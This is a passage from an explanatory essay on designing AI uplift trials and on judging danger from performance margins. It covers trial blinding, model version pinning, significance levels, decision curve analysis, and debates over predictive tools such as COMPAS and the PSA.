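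Expectations are harder to control, because people know whether they have a chatbot. Participants in the control group may feel disadvantaged and give up early, which would exaggerate the uplift. Adding an arm with an older model helps. If both models appear in the same plain interface under the same name, participants can't easily tell which one they have, so the comparison between the two models is nearly blind.

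Skill with AI also varies, so researchers can train everyone before random assignment, as Hong and colleagues did, and test how well each person uses a model. They can then divide the skilled and unskilled users evenly between the arms. People who rely on AI every day may refuse to join a trial that could leave them without it. That would remove some of the people who gain most from a model, so researchers should record how many decline and why.

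### Fixing the model and the analysis

Paskov and colleagues rated nine difficulties by how specific each is to language models. They gave the highest rating only to the difficulty of ensuring that participants get the intervention the researchers intended. A drug stays the same during a trial, but a developer can update a model or its safety filters overnight. Participants tested in March may therefore have used a different system from those tested in May, even though both systems had the same name.

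The guidelines recommend pinning the model version. Researchers should also record the instructions given to the model, its settings, its tools and the state of its filters. But a pinned model may be out of date by the time the trial ends. If the developer can't guarantee a fixed version, researchers should run all arms in parallel and log the date of every session, so that an update doesn't affect one arm more than another.

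Whether to leave the safety filters on depends on the claim being tested. A trial without filters measures what the model could contribute if someone stole it or got around its safeguards, while leaving them on measures the product as the public gets it, including the effect of refusals.

Graders should not know which arm a piece of work came from. This is easy when they test a physical sample but difficult when they read a plan, because AI-written text has a recognisable style. Researchers can hide some of that style by having participants fill in a fixed form with short answers, then check the blinding by asking graders to guess each participant's arm. If the graders guess much better than chance, they were not blind, and their scores may reflect what they think of AI.

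Registering the plan in advance stops researchers from choosing the most favorable of many possible results. The registration should include the main outcome, the main comparison, the sample size, the rule for excluding participants and the smallest uplift that would matter. For a sensitive topic, researchers can deposit the plan with a trusted third party and publish it later with the dangerous details removed. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, including three that the researchers did not expect to publish because of proprietary or security concerns.

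The guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, rather than the usual 0.05. At that level, detecting a doubling from 6% would take about 604 people per arm instead of 356. The stricter level makes sense for a claim that a model helps, since it reduces false alarms. But at a fixed sample size it also makes a trial more likely to miss real uplift, which is the more dangerous mistake when a company wants to show that its model is safe. Such a company should have to show that the upper end of the confidence interval is below the smallest uplift that matters, as in an equivalence test.

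A second analyst should rerun the calculations from the raw data. The guidelines cite evidence that about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share their data and code.

A company can act before a trial is finished. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it applied the safeguards for its High biological threshold as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

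### An example plan

The stand-in task below is to build a colorimeter, a device that measures the strength of a coloured liquid by how much light passes through it. The task is harmless, but it requires people to find information, choose parts, work with their hands and diagnose faults. The result would show how much a model helps with that kind of work, but would not by itself be evidence about biology.

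| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the new model help people with a science degree but no electronics training to build a working instrument? |
| Task | Build a colorimeter from a box of parts, some of them unsuitable, and measure the food colouring in an unlabelled sample |
| Arms | Search; search and packet; search and older downloadable model; search and new model |
| Model alone | The new model writes 20 sets of instructions, and a technician follows each exactly |
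| Pilot | 30 people with search; adjust the time or the parts until roughly 40% succeed |
| Participants | 400 new people, 100 per arm, balanced by skill with AI |
| Time | One hour of training for everyone before random assignment, then six supervised hours |
| Main outcome | A reading within 10% of the true concentration |
| Milestones | The circuit responds to light; readings change steadily with the strength of known samples |
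| Main comparison | New model against search |
| Other comparisons | New model against packet, and new model against older model, each with its 95% interval |
| Separation | Supplied computers, AI sites and AI search answers blocked, phones collected, all use logged |
| Models | Fixed versions in identical interfaces with no model names |
| Grading | Software compares the reading with the true value and does not record the arm |
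| Analysis | Everyone counts in the assigned arm, and people who leave early count as failures |
| Registration | Public, before the first participant of the main trial arrives |

If 40% of the search arm succeeds, a trial needs 97 people per arm for 80% power to detect a rise to 60%. At the stricter significance level of 0.005, it needs 165 per arm. If participants earn $25 an hour for seven hours and each uses $30 of parts, the 400 participants cost about $82,000, not counting staff and rooms.

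Suppose 40 people succeed with search, 58 with the packet, 52 with the older model and 62 with the new one. The new model leads search by 22 points (95% interval about 8 to 36), which is significant even at the stricter level. It leads the older model by 10 points (about −4 to 24) and the packet by 4 points (about −10 to 18).

The developer could truthfully announce that the model raised the success rate by more than half, but the trial would not show whether the model helps more than a packet of public documents. A follow-up trial would need about 2,350 people in each of two arms to detect a true four-point lead over the packet, and it would be worth the cost only if a four-point difference mattered.

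## From a margin to a judgement of danger

The margin alone doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, because danger also depends on what people can do with each method. In the example trial, the new model did about as well as a packet of public documents. If the task had been dangerous, that result would not have been enough for the developer to conclude that the model was harmless, nor would a clear win have been enough for a critic to conclude that it was dangerous.

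### When a tie does not mean harmless

A simple method can do harm by itself. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which US courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that its weights appear to come from a logistic regression, rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) states that the PSA's thresholds are badly wrong there, so courts detain too many people. An AI model that made the same predictions would do the same harm.

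A model that is only as accurate as people may still be far cheaper or faster, as GPT-4 was at profiling Reddit users. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and had it identify pseudonymous users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They say the agent did what would take a dedicated investigator hours. If each account took three hours, one investigator would need about 15 working years for 10,000 accounts. Most pseudonymous users have been safe because nobody would spend that much time on them, and a model that does the same work much faster removes that protection even if it is no more accurate than the investigator.

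Two methods with the same score can also be right about different people, so using both might work better than using either alone. Tan and colleagues tested this with COMPAS and the untrained participants. Always picking whichever score was right would have given an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.72 for people and 0.71 for COMPAS, but that requires knowing in advance who will reoffend. The best practical combination, a weighted average, reached 0.74, a gain within the margin of error. Picking one of the two scores at random for each defendant gave 0.72 or 0.73, depending on whether the participants had seen the defendants' race.

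The experiment therefore doesn't show that people and COMPAS do better together. But Tan and colleagues point out that a judge, unlike the participants, may know things that the tool doesn't. After a tie, researchers should score the combination on new cases before deciding whether it helps.

Finally, a tie applies only to the model tested, and newer models may do better, as some already do on tasks from Active Site's laboratory trial. Re-identification shows how large the change can be. Older methods needed structured data, such as lists of film ratings, while those of Lermen and colleagues work on ordinary posts. At best, these newer methods identified 68% of the people at 90% *precision*, the share of identifications that are correct. For 1,000 accounts, that would mean 680 correct identifications and about 76 wrong ones. The best method without a language model identified almost nobody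 at 90% precision. A weak language model would probably have tied with the older methods near zero, and that tie would not have shown how well later models would perform.

A tie is reassuring when the simple method is already free, general and in use. Suppose a model's guesses of household income from a postcode are no more accurate than published census averages. Anyone can look up the averages, they cover every postcode, and advertisers already use them. Releasing the model would add very little danger, provided an equivalence test supports the tie.

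All three conditions matter. A word-count classifier isn't free if it needs thousands of labelled users, or general if it works on only one forum. A popular chatbot could still spread the use of a free, general method that hardly anyone knows about. Even when all three conditions hold, the tie shows only that the model adds little; lenders could still use the census averages to refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods.

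### When a win changes nothing

Suppose an agency screens 10,000 people for benefit fraud, and 100 of them (1%) are committing it. Its current method catches 70 of the 100, so its *sensitivity* (true-positive rate) is 70%. It clears 90% of the 9,900 honest people, so its *specificity* is 90%, and it wrongly flags the other 990. A new model has the same specificity but catches 80 of the 100.

- With the current method, 70 ÷ (70 + 990) = 6.6% of flags are correct.
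- With the new model, 80 ÷ (80 + 990) = 7.5% are correct.

The new model misses a third fewer frauds, a margin of 0.33 in sensitivity. But if the agency has to be more than half sure before it stops someone's payments, it can't act on a flag from either method. Reducing false flags would help much more. With the old sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, there would be 99 false flags, and 41% of all flags would be correct.

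The same margin can matter to an agency that makes a different decision. If officials interview everyone who is flagged, they find ten more frauds with the new model for only ten more interviews. Anyone who claims that a better model is more dangerous, or more useful, should therefore name a decision that would change.

A model can also be dangerous without any useful margin, because it harms people it wrongly flags. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud that the Netherlands introduced in 2013. It led to false accusations against 30,000 parents and to debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions rested on incorrect data, and the parents had no way to challenge them. The prime minister and the cabinet eventually resigned.

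As in membership inference, an attacker who needs only a few hits cares most about the model's most confident predictions. A blackmailer would prefer a third method that caught only five of the 100 frauds but wrongly flagged one honest person, because five of its six flags would be correct. The likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, a membership inference attack, is ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. A small average margin is therefore no evidence of safety until researchers have also checked the most confident predictions.

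### Valuing a margin by what people do with it

Doctors face the same problem when a new test is slightly more accurate than an old one. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed a way to compare tests by their consequences, using only the data that researchers had already used to evaluate them.

The method starts from the *threshold probability*, the lowest probability at which someone would act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

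Those odds, written *w*, convert false positives into the same unit as true positives:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

Vickers and colleagues compare this to the calculation of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and needs an exchange rate to work out the profit. The result, called net benefit, is the number of true positives per person after subtracting the false positives, weighted by the harm they do. Researchers compare it with the net benefit of two policies that need no model, acting on everybody and acting on nobody. Acting on nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

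The table applies the formula to the fraud example. To make the numbers easier to read, it gives the net benefit per 10,000 people.

| Threshold for acting | Current method | New model | Flag everyone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 70 | 0 | New model |
| 5% | 18 | 28 | −421 | New model |
| 7% | −5 | 5 | −645 | New model |
| 10% | −40 | −30 | −1,000 | Flag nobody |
| 50% | −920 | −910 | −9,800 | Flag nobody |

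The new model is always ten ahead of the current method, but the value of that lead depends on the threshold. An agency with a threshold of 5% finds ten more frauds with no more false flags. At 7%, screening is worthwhile with the new model but not with the current method. Above 7.5%, the agency should flag nobody, so the lead is irrelevant. A *decision curve* plots these numbers against the threshold.

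Someone who compares the two methods by accuracy is using the bottom row, usually without realising it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy weights both kinds of error equally. In criminal sentencing, that means treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Flores and colleagues reviewed papers from 2024 and found that accuracy was still the most common measure at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. The Brier score averages over every possible threshold, including those that nobody would choose. Flores and colleagues derived a version that averages only over a plausible range, which suits cases where researchers know only roughly the threshold at which people would act.

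Net benefit can also reveal a harmful model that has a good AUC. If a programming error divided every predicted risk by ten, the ranking of patients and the AUC would stay the same. But a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told 4% and would probably decline the biopsy.

Net benefit can also account for the burden of using a model. Vickers and colleagues ask how many people one would be willing to test to find one true case if the test were perfect, then subtract one divided by that number from the net benefit. Suppose the new fraud model needs a long questionnaire, and the agency would give it to at most 1,000 people to find one fraud. The subtraction is then 1 ÷ 1,000, or ten per 10,000 people, which cancels the new model's entire lead.

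Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who must choose now should take the option with the highest expected benefit, even if its lead is not statistically significant. They compare this to choosing the bus route that has been faster on average. The advice suits an agency choosing between two methods of similar cost, but it doesn't justify a public claim that one model is more dangerous than another. Such a claim still needs an interval around the margin, which also helps show whether more research is worthwhile.

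A judgement of danger needs one more step, because a decision curve reflects the values of whoever acts on the flags. A scammer who sends a threatening email to the wrong person loses almost nothing, so the scammer's threshold may be 1% or lower. At that threshold, both methods in the table are worth using for the scammer, but the threshold leaves out the harm to the 990 honest people who receive the threat. Researchers can calculate net benefit once with the attacker's threshold and again with a threshold that counts the harm to people wrongly flagged. For a malicious use, they must also count each correct flag as a harm to the person exposed. If the attacker gains and everyone else loses, the model is dangerous even though most of its flags are wrong.

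### The dispute over prediction in institutions

Wang and colleagues doubt that institutions should make such decisions by prediction at all. They use the term *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They identified 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight in detail, including a hiring tool, a system that Facebook uses to predict suicide, and COMPAS.

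They make seven objections and find at least circumstantial evidence for each of them in all eight cases. One is that social outcomes are hard to predict, and here they cite the tie between COMPAS and the two-feature formula. Other objections would stand even if COMPAS had won easily:

- The target may be wrong. Arrests stand in for crimes, but they also depend on where police patrol.
- The decision may change the outcome. Setting a higher bail for a defendant with a high predicted risk can make that defendant more likely to reoffend.
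- Past decisions may distort the data. One hospital model learned that asthma patients had a lower risk of readmission, because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care.

Replacing COMPAS with a formula that fits on a card would make decisions easier to challenge, but the formula would still predict arrests. Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to justify each system before anyone uses it. Their alternatives include published eligibility rules and, for scarce opportunities such as research grants, a lottery among qualified applicants, though they accept that this may be unsuitable for setting bail.

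Defenders reply that algorithms should be compared with the officials who decide now. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan argue in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (2024) that officials often rank cases badly. In data from New York City, judges jailed about 10% of defendants with almost no predicted risk of missing court, while releasing nearly half of some groups whose risk was as high as 80%. In a simulation, letting an algorithm decide cut detentions by up to 40% with no increase in missed court dates or crime. Ludwig and colleagues estimate that if judges achieved even a quarter of that gain, the city would detain about 1,000 fewer people a year and save $34.5 million.

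A tool can thus be far from perfect and still improve on unaided judgement. Tan and colleagues cite an analysis of 136 studies in which mechanical predictions were on average 10% more accurate than human ones, though people did better in a few. Ludwig and colleagues conclude only that governments should invest in developing and testing such tools, not that they should adopt them widely now. One of these three researchers runs the research centre that helped to build New York's newer tool.

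The simulation has two weaknesses as evidence. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. The algorithm was also complex, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. A short formula might have achieved much of the gain, so it is the obvious baseline to add.

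Better predictions also help only if judges use them well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial with judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received PSA recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongful leniency and wrongful severity did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. The PSA's own recommendations were wrong more often than judges deciding alone. The trial is evidence against a large benefit from the PSA in that court, but a better tool might help more. Another study found that when judges overrode an algorithm's advice, some made better decisions than it had recommended and others made worse ones.

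Sometimes an institution would gain more by spending its money on something other than prediction. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, consider an office that wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population but can screen only a fifth of the population. By their formula, predictions with an R² of 0.25 would find about 44% of that group. Raising R² to 0.45, a big improvement for a social outcome, would find about 54%. Screening two-fifths of the population with the original predictions would find about 69%.

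They found a similar pattern in data on German jobseekers. Expanding screening usually helped more than improving predictions, except when predictions explained almost none or almost all of the variation. The better investment still depends on what each costs. The analysis also assumes that a false alarm does no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of job training but not for detention.

The two sides disagree more about who should have to prove what than about which evidence would help. Wang and colleagues object that accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, and Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how officials will respond until a tool is in use. Both points are reasons to run trials that measure decisions and their effects. All four critics have since worked with researchers from the field trial on a paper about connecting prediction with intervention (Liu,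 Raji and colleagues, 2025).

### What each result licenses

The table assumes a strong baseline and enough cases to tell the four results apart.

| Result against the best simple method | What one may conclude | What to check before judging the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Loses | The simple method is the better predictor on this test | Whether anyone already relies on the model, whom its errors hurt, and whether the simple method is itself harmful |
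| Ties | The score is no evidence of a special ability | Cost, speed, the two methods combined, and newer models; if the simple method is free, general and in use, the model adds little danger |
| Wins narrowly | The model probably uses some information that the simple method misses | Whether any decision changes at the real base rate, and how often the most confident predictions are right |
| Wins widely | The ability is real for these cases and this population | Whether it holds elsewhere, who could use it and against whom, and, for hazardous tasks, whether people achieve more with the model in a controlled trial |
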